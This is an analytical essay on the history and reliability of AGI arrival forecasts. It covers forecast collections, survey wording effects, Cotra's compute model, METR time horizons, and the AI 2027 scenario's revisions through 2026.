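But the collection covers a shorter period than the complaint does. Most of its forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so large differences between them would be surprising. It also has too few forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s to establish how far ahead forecasters typically placed AGI in those decades.

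The predicted distance to AGI seems to have grown after the first boom, then settled at about 30 years. All six forecasts from before 1980 were shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

There are two reasons not to rely much on the 1.6%. The six forecasts were not independent, since the founders of AI knew one another and shared many beliefs. Doubters are also missing from the early record. Armstrong observed that early sceptics often called AI impossible, which gave him no date to enter. Later sceptics tended to say it would take a century or two, so the average forecast could have grown longer just because sceptics began to give numbers. The 1972 survey of computer scientists, in which the typical answer was fifty years, also suggests that the field was less optimistic than its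 most quoted members.

### Who gets into the collection

About 70% of the 65 forecasts came from the three groups that Muehlhauser picked out: the earliest AI scientists, the 1990s futurists and people interviewed by Alexander Kruel. Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI. Many of the forecasts therefore came from sources close to the searchers. Muehlhauser thinks that people with contacts among machine-learning researchers might have found a fairly different set.

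Publication also favours forecasts with near dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People tend to publish opinions they expect to surprise others. Someone who thinks AGI is ten years away has more reason to write about its dangers than someone who thinks it is a hundred years away, and publishers have more reason to print the ten-year forecast.

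People who compile forecasts can add to the problem. The original list included Kurzweil's prediction from his bet with Mitchell Kapor but not Kapor's opposite prediction. Several entries of "70 years" came from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The list kept only the first answer, so the number depended mostly on the question. AI Impacts tried to correct such cases, but some omissions can't be detected. For example, people writing books about life in 2050 will mention AGI if they expect it before then, but may see no reason to if they expect it in 2080.

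AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who think human-level AI is achievable soon are more likely to become AI researchers, and especially AGI researchers. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 forecasts from that period, although their field was much smaller than the rest of AI. They may also have known something the others did not, and the effects of knowledge and optimism cannot be separated using the forecasts alone.

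Surveys should suffer less from these problems, because people who would never volunteer a date will answer a questionnaire. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three surveys gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, three roughly agreed with them, and one gave a date two years earlier. AI Impacts estimates that public statements give earlier dates than surveys, by about a decade or somewhat less. The comparison is rough, partly because it counts Kruel's interviews both as a survey and as statements.

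This kind of selection could keep published forecasts about twenty years ahead even if nobody habitually chose that figure. Suppose that people publish a date only when they expect AGI in 10 to 30 years. Such people might have been 5% of the field in 1975 and half of it in 2010, but the published forecasts would centre on roughly twenty years both times. As the field became more optimistic, the number of forecasts would rise while their typical distance stayed the same. The collection does contain far more forecasts from after 2000 than from the 1970s and 1980s, although recent ones were probably also easier to find.

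### Whether people predict AGI just before their own death

Another explanation for the dates, the Maes-Garreau law, is wishful thinking. People expect exciting technologies to arrive just in time for them to benefit. Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named the law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes had compared when people expected to be able to copy their minds into computers with when they would turn 70. According to Brooks, her colleague at MIT, the two dates matched for every person.

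Maes did not keep her data. Kelly collected forecasts of the singularity and found that about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. This is much weaker than what Maes had reported, because a date within a forecaster's lifetime may still be decades before their death, and 100 is a generous life expectancy.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 55 forecasts of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* instead measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and how far away they put AGI. If the law were true, a 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would put AGI about 50 years away and a 60-year-old would put it about 20 years away, so the correlation would be strongly negative.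 It was −0.017, which is practically zero.

AI Impacts suggests that the law may still hold for predictions about copying minds into computers, because that technology might save the forecaster from death, while human-level AI by itself would not. There is hardly any evidence that the law holds for predictions about human-level AI.

The lack of a correlation with age also counts against one form of the theory that forecasters choose dates to protect their reputations. A forecaster who wants to retire before anyone can prove her wrong needs a date about 30 years away if she is 35, but only a few years away if she is 60. If many forecasters reasoned like this, older ones would predict that AGI would arrive sooner. But the result does not show whether forecasters tend to answer "twenty years" at any age.

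### How a constant distance can be reasonable

Armstrong thought it extraordinarily unlikely that well-informed modern experts would give the same spread of predicted waits for AGI as their biased predecessors. But a forecaster can reasonably predict the same wait for decades if she thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, perhaps because it depends on one idea that somebody could have at any time.

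Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it still has not arrived after *n* years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Her median date comes when this reaches one half:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.5.

For a median 20 years away, p = 1 − 0.5^(1/20), which is about 0.034, or 3.4% a year.

In 1960, this forecaster gives 1980 as her median date. When 1980 comes without AGI, she still gives each future year a 3.4% chance, so her median moves to 2000, and in 2000 it moves to 2020. Her date has moved by forty years, but her estimate of the yearly chance has not changed. If 3.4% was correct, she had a one in eight chance (0.5³) of missing all three dates, which is unlikely but not very surprising.

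AI Impacts points out that some reasonable opinions about the date of AGI look the same after time has passed. A participant in the forum discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* noted that this is true of only one kind of probability curve, and that under any other kind the forecast will change because AGI has not arrived. For example, a forecaster who expects AGI when computers reach a certain power has a fixed date in mind, so the time remaining in her forecast should shrink every year.

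The weakness of the steady-chance defence is that nobody knows the yearly chance. Suppose the forecaster starts out thinking that 3.4% and 1% are equally likely. The chance of forty years passing without AGI is 25% under the higher figure and 67% under the lower one. After those forty years, her odds should therefore move from even to nearly 3 to 1 in favour of 1%, and her median estimate of the years until AGI should rise. A model from Open Philanthropy updates in a similar way. It treats years, researchers' working time and computing power as attempts that might have produced AGI, and lowers the chance of success as the attempts fail.

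Progress in AI should have the opposite effect by raising the yearly chance. The two effects could cancel and leave the distance unchanged, but it would be quite a coincidence for them to do so over several decades. A steady yearly chance also explains only why one person's forecast would stay the same distance ahead, not why many different people would choose about twenty years, since each would have to settle on a yearly chance close to 3.4%.

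### Telling a steady chance from a habit

A forecaster's probabilities for the near future would help to show which explanation is right. If she believes in a steady chance of 3.4% a year, she must give AGI about a 16% chance of arriving within five years, 29% within ten and 90% within about 66. Someone who predicts AGI in twenty years but thinks it practically impossible in the next five must have a different reason for her date, or may have no reason for it.

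Most entries in the MIRI collection give only one date, so they cannot show whether forecasters expected AGI to become more likely each year, but surveys that ask for dates at more than one probability can. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, reported that recent surveys had usually put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050 and the 10% date in the 2020s. If respondents had expected the same chance of AGI every year, those 50% dates would have implied a 10% date before 2020. They apparently thought the yearly chance would rise for a while, so their predicted time until AGI should have shrunk as the years passed.

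Knowing the forecasters' reasons would also help. Grace looked for the reasoning behind public forecasts, found little, and guessed that most were close to gut reactions. Gut reactions are not necessarily biased, but if forecasters never had a steady yearly chance of AGI in mind, it is hard to use one to defend predictions that always put AGI the same number of years away.

The most direct test is how forecasters respond to a large, unexpected advance. Those who say twenty years out of habit will keep saying it, while those who believe AGI has a steady chance of arriving each year should raise that chance and move their dates closer. The test requires following the same people over time, which the MIRI collection mostly does not do. Shane Legg, one of the few forecasters with a long record, has kept his date near 2028. The median date on Metaculus, where many different people contribute to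 each forecast, has moved decades closer since 2020. A habit of saying twenty years would not have produced either pattern.

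## What surveys of researchers have said since 1972

Surveys are the best record of what AI researchers as a group have expected. In 1972 the median answer put human-level AI about 50 years away. Around 2010 the usual figure was 30 to 40 years, and by the end of 2024 it was about 17. So researchers as a group did not repeatedly promise AGI within twenty years. But their answers depend so heavily on the wording of the question that no single date from these surveys deserves much trust.

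### Michie's survey of 1972

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take for machines to reach the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and Grace counts 63 respondents instead of 67.)

In the 1972 survey, the most optimistic 27% of respondents expected artificial general intelligence by 1992, and the next 32% expected it by 2022. These respondents, 59% of the total, were too early. The other 42% were right, since they had said only that it would take more than fifty years.

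A majority was therefore wrong, but most of that majority had been much more cautious than the field's reputation suggests. In 1960 Herbert Simon had predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and fewer than three in ten of Michie's respondents chose a date that near. Grace puts their median forecast at fifty years, longer than in almost every survey between Michie's and 2015.

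The median of 50 years may be a little too high. Michie seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years would have had to round up or down. If the true estimates in the 20-to-50-year group were spread evenly, half of all respondents expected it within about 42 years, or by 2014.

The survey also came late in the first boom, 16 years after the Dartmouth workshop, when researchers had had time to become discouraged. A survey in 1962 might have found more agreement with Simon, but the other surveys Grace knew of on the question all came three decades or more after Michie's.

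Researchers in 2023 were more optimistic than Michie's respondents in 1972. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of its respondents when there would be an even chance that HLMI existed, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Adamczewski, the median answer was 20 years, so about half of them chose 20 years or less, while 27% of Michie's respondents had chosen 20 years. HLMI is also a more demanding standard than the intelligence of an adult, which Michie's survey used.

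### The surveys of 2005 to 2013

Researchers began to run such surveys again in 2005, and Grace reports that most of the median forecasts were 30 to 40 years away. The best known is Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. In total, 170 people (31%) replied.

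Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They defined HLMI more loosely, as machines that could do most professions about as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, which put the 50% date about 27 years after the survey.

The result is weighted towards people with a special interest in AGI, since 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences. Only 29 of the 100 most cited authors answered, and their median 50% date was 2050, ten years later than the whole group's. The 10% date has passed without a machine that meets the definition, as anyone who gave such a machine a 10% chance by then would have expected.

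### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It writes to everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation or interest in AGI. The 2022 survey covered two machine-learning conferences, and surveys since 2023 have covered five conferences and a journal.

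Most people who are asked to take part in these surveys ignore the request, which could skew the results if they think differently from those who answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants and sent many reminders. About 15% of those it contacted that year answered, a somewhat smaller share than in 2016. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

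The response rate then fell further. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were collected 21 months earlier, so they do not show how researchers reacted to the systems of 2025 and 2026.

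The known gaps in the sample suggest that the dates may be slightly later than the field as a whole would give. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI sooner. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. If these researchers share their employers' optimism, their underrepresentation also makes the dates later. On the other hand, Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are hopeful about the field, which a higher response rate would not correct.

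### The dates and how they have moved

The table gives the year by which respondents in each round put a 50% chance on each of the two milestones, and how far away that year was at the time.

| Round | Answers analysed | HLMI | Years ahead | Full automation of labor | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
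| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 17 | 2098 | 73 |

Published versions differ slightly because of rounding and revision. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), a preliminary account, gave 2059 as that year's HLMI date, and Portfolio puts the latest distance at 18 years.

Researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the first round to 2042 in the last. If they had always placed HLMI 45 years ahead, the date would have moved to 2069. The time left until the forecast date shrank by about 28 years. Eight or nine of those years passed between the rounds, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion.

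Most of the change came after August 2022. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by one year, as it would if researchers had a particular year in mind and were getting closer to it. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by December 2024.

Differences between samples are unlikely to explain much of the shift, although AI Impacts draws a new sample each time. It added four venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new and old venues held similar opinions. They also tested the change between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who were asked to give years. If opinion had not changed, there would have been about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a difference that large.

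Over a longer period, the surveys look worse for the forecasters. The median date was 2022 in Michie's 1972 survey and 2060 in the one AI Impacts ran in 2022, so the date moved 38 years later over a span of 50 years. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but it resembles the complaint that AGI is always twenty years away, with forty or fifty years instead of twenty. Since 2022 the distance has shrunk, which breaks that pattern.

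The forecast date for full automation of labor receded even faster for a time, moving 28 years later in the six years between the first two rounds. It then moved 66 years earlier in the next two and a half years. No development in AI between 2016 and 2022 obviously made full automation more remote without doing the same to HLMI.

A shrinking distance also doesn't mean the new dates are right. Researchers could have learned something from recent systems or become too excited about them, and the table would look the same either way.

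### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

In 2023 the respondents who filled in years put HLMI 17 years away, and those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers shows the difference in more detail:

- People who had to name years typically gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50.
- People who had to name probabilities typically gave it a 10% chance within 10 years, a 30% chance within 20 and a 50% chance within 40.

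Because respondents were randomly assigned a form, the two groups should have held similar beliefs, yet one put HLMI twice as far away as the other. Respondents asked for years also gave earlier dates in 2016 and 2022. Müller and Bostrom used only that form, so their 2040 date may be early partly because of how they asked the question.

The reason for the effect is unknown. Respondents may take the numbers in a question as a guide to what a sensible answer looks like. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may spread her probabilities across them, and someone asked for the year that corresponds to a 90% probability may feel she should name one she can imagine.

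Despite this effect, a reader can be fairly confident that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but much less confident that they expected it in 2047. AI Impacts used both forms of the question in every round, so a constant bias cannot explain a change in the date. Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years.

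### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labor, which concerns occupations instead of tasks, is larger still. It was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest round.

The gap between the two questions is clearest in the raw answers about the next twenty years. Among the people AI Impacts asked for probabilities in 2023, those asked about HLMI typically gave a 30% chance, while those asked about full automation typically gave 2%.

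Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so a group that gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 30% chance should give full automation at least a 30% chance. These respondents gave it 2%.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so the two groups presumably held similar views on average. If the groups had swapped questions, the people who said 30% would probably have said something close to 2%.

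This suggests that most respondents work out a date for AGI only when asked. Small details in the question, such as a preceding list of jobs, can move their answers by decades. Similarly, someone who has never thought about driving from Paris to Rome may guess a distance and a driving time that are inconsistent with each other. Researchers know a great deal about AI, but as Grace and colleagues say, they are not experts in forecasting it. In 2023, only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of machines smarter than people.

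Forecasts for more distant milestones have also moved much more. Between 2022 and 2023, the average forecast for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, moved one year earlier, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for full automation moved 48. Some of this difference is to be expected, since a forecast for 2060 has more room to move than a forecast for 2030. But it could also be because respondents had definite ideas about the narrower tasks and only vague ones about full automation.

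In a third approach, which didn't require respondents to think about AGI directly, AI Impacts asked them how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had taken place since they began working in it. If a researcher had worked on machine translation for ten years and thought that a third of the progress needed when they started had been made in that time, the rest would take another twenty years at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation.

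This gives the HLMI date a little support, but the method has two flaws that bias the estimate in opposite directions. It ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. It also gives a typical date for a single area, while HLMI depends on the slowest area.

Adamczewski's merged analysis of the two questions puts the 50% date at 2073. This is a reasonable compromise for anyone who wants a single answer, but it falls between 2047 and 2116 because of how the question was split, and no large group of researchers has expressed a belief in that date.

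### How widely the respondents disagree

Researchers also disagree more than the averages show. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The middle 70% of answers ranged from 2030 to 2073, or 7 to 50 years away. That year's larger sample made the estimate of the average more precise, but Grace and colleagues stress that individual forecasts had not moved closer together.

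Respondents were divided on full automation. Adamczewski looked at the chances they gave it by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. Few put the chance near 50% in those years, so the official 50% date of 2116 is roughly a balance between the two groups, and hardly any respondents held that view themselves.

Averaging can produce strange dates in such a case. Suppose three quarters of a group are certain that full automation will be possible by 2200, and the rest give it no chance for the next thousand years. The average probability reaches 75% in 2200 and then stays there for centuries. Something similar happened with the real answers. With the averaging method that AI Impacts has always used, Adamczewski calculated an 80% date of 2843 for full automation. He preferred to take the median probability for each year, although he had little confidence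 that this was the better choice.

Adamczewski recommends that anyone who reports these surveys also show how much the respondents disagree. For example, a quarter of the respondents put the chance of automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a fixed panel of experts on AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report that introduced the panel, describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

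In April and May 2026 the panel answered a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, as measured in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work.

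Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it would happen. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, on that assumption, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

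Because of the assumption, 2050 is not the experts' 50% date for AGI. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI at any time this century. The overall chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%,

and the chance by 2065 is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The year in which the overall chance reaches 50% therefore lies between these, at around 2057. (This treats the median answers as if a single person had given them all, so it is only approximate.) A headline that read "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be about seven years too early.

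The institute's definition of AGI requires a machine to beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly everything they do at a desk. HLMI is even more demanding in most respects, because it includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A machine could meet the institute's definition even if it couldn't do plumbing, failed at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times a salary. One would therefore expect people to date AGI earlier than HLMI. The panel dated it later, at 2050 or about 2057 compared with 2042 for HLMI, even though it answered after a further 16 months of progress in AI.

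Differences between the panel and the AI Impacts sample could account for this. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may be more sceptical than people who build AI systems. It also had to predict when most of its own members would agree, which might happen some years after the system appeared. The two surveys do not contain enough information to separate these explanations from the effect of wording.

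Surveys that set a lower bar for AGI get much earlier dates. The Cybernews poll, which Playtech reported, defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of its respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, about two thirds in all. The poll is weak evidence about the field because it had only 103 respondents. They were also less sure how AGI would be reached than when, since 52.4% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough.

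Unlike all the other surveys, the institute's panel returns to the same people. In 2026 it repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. If the institute repeats its question about AGI, it can see how individual forecasters revise their dates. AI Impacts cannot do this because it uses a new sample in every round.

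## What has been forecast since GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Since 2020 most published forecasts of AGI have moved to much earlier dates, many of them now within ten years, though several well-known forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The heads of AI companies have given some of the shortest timelines on record, and few of their predicted dates have passed. Today's forecasters have better measurements than the founders of AI had, but they still have to judge how far a measured trend must continue before AI systems count as AGI.

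### Cotra's model of 2020

A few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a long draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Hans Moravec, Cotra compared computers with the brain and extrapolated falling prices. But Moravec had asked when a computer could match the brain's speed, while she asked when somebody could afford to *train* such a system, which takes far more computing. Her model has five steps:

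1. Estimate how much computing the brain does. Her central figure was 10¹⁵ operations per second, with a wide margin.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Cotra used six answers. The lowest treats training like growing up. A brain running for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. The highest counts all the computing done by nervous systems in the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. The other four imagine a neural network on roughly the scale of the brain, or one with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and differ in how much training it needs.
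3. Give each answer a probability, and keep some back in case none of them is enough. Cotra kept back 10%.
4. Forecast how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement, how fast computing will get cheaper, and how much somebody will be willing to spend.
5. For each future year, add up the probabilities of the answers that have become affordable.

An example with round numbers shows how the date is calculated. Suppose that training needs 10³⁴ operations, and that a billion dollars bought 10²⁶ in 2020, which is 100 million times too few. If companies become willing to spend a hundred times as much, the cost of training must still fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. If better algorithms halve the number of operations needed every two and a half years, and the price per operation halves equally fast, the cost will have halved 20 times by 2045. If training needed 10³⁶ operations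 instead, the date would be about eight years later.

Cotra's median was near 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers work so differently that comparing them gives no information about when AGI will arrive, and he cited Moravec's early dates as a warning. Cotra used a range of estimates, so she avoided Moravec's mistake of relying on one figure for the brain. But she chose the weights by judgement, and the estimates differed by a factor of 10¹⁷.

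In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to lead to transformative AI, and that such a system might need less training than she had assumed. In a discussion in late 2023, she gave a median of 2036 for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs. She now works at METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes her saying in November 2026 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research.

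### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus runs two long-standing questions about general AI. Between 2020 and February 2026, the median forecast for the harder one moved from about 2070 to 2033. It requires a single system to pass a long conversation test, do well on a broad set of exams and programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a model car.

The median forecast for the easier question, on "weakly general AI", has recently moved the other way, from 2027 in August 2025 to 2028 in July 2026. The predicted date therefore stayed roughly two years away. This is a small example of what people complain about when they say AGI is always the same distance away.

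The test may be partly to blame. A single system has to pass a form of the Turing test, score well on a reading puzzle and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Turing test follows the rules of a prize competition last held in 2019. A forecaster might expect AI to be capable enough by 2027 but doubt that anyone would test a single system on all four parts by then.

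### What METR's task lengths measure

Test scores are a poor guide to long-run progress because AI systems soon reach the top of any one test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that take experts eight hours. It recorded how long each task takes a skilled person, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

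METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that, after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, recent growth was tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer raise that share as quickly.

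Small choices in how forecasters use the measure greatly change the forecast date. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported two horizons for that model, which came out in November 2025. The table shows how long AI would take to get from each horizon to a month of human work (167 hours) at two doubling rates.

| Success rate required | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Wait if it doubles every 7 months | Wait if it doubles every 4 months |
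|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |

The horizons are also uncertain. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data.

Completing a month-long software task also doesn't make a system AGI. Second Thoughts complained that readers had taken the original study as confirmation of AGI within five years, when it had little bearing on AGI and, if anything, was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. By August 2026, some of the measure's main users had similar doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

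### Why "AI 2027" was not a median

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of the period, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Eli Lifland and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, both of the AI Futures Project, wrote it with three others. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a concrete story gives critics something definite to dispute and feels more real to readers than an abstract argument.

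The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but many readers took the title as the date by which they expected it. A forecaster might, for example, give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives AGI only a 30% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and her median falls in 2029.

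*Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a co-author of the scenario, appeared on Astral Codex Ten when the scenario came out in April 2025. According to the post, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI would take over AI research moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other co-authors' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. The post suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the ways things might go.

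Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) disclosed at once that the scenario in *AI 2027* differed from their own probabilities, but they did so in a separate post. They added a note to the scenario itself only in November 2025, after the misunderstanding had spread. If 2027 ends without AGI, the scenario will not have come true, but the probabilities they gave in 2025 will be only slightly less credible.

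### Kokotajlo's date, out and back

Kokotajlo has published his changes of mind more fully than almost any other forecaster. He defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. This definition is stricter than most.

| When he gave the forecast | His median date |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
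| Late 2020 | 2030 |
| End of 2022 to early 2025 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| January 2026 | About the end of 2030 |
| April 2026 | About the middle of 2029 |

The largest change in his median forecast, 40 years, came before the end of 2020. Since then his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030, so the predicted wait has shrunk from ten years to about three. If he had kept predicting a ten-year wait, his median would now be 2036.

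#### The move later in 2025

News reports of Kokotajlo's move to a later date mixed up the milestones. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese editor 一色, gave the model's representative dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The article's headline called the automated coder AGI. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, relaying a story from *The Guardian*, said that the forecasters now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. That was true of Lifland, whose median for the automated coder was early 2032, but Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

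HotNews.ro also quoted Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, who said that many people had lengthened their timelines during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

#### The move back in 2026

By April 2026 the project had reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) gave METR's revised measurements and newer models' results among the reasons. He had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If models' horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer.

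In August the authors reported slightly shorter timelines and a new preferred method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. They also clarified that their forecasts assumed development "as fast as is technically feasible".

Three months later they shortened their timelines much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This means AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so some of their medians for AGI fell before the end of 2027 and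 others after it.

#### The METR report behind the change

Their main reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic, published five days earlier. Its staff had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, from about 15 points a year to about 29. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly what the two figures give:

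1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Kokotajlo's model had given such a speed-up by November 2026 less than a 4% chance.

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. METR also thought it might be underestimating future progress if AI took over more research tasks. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

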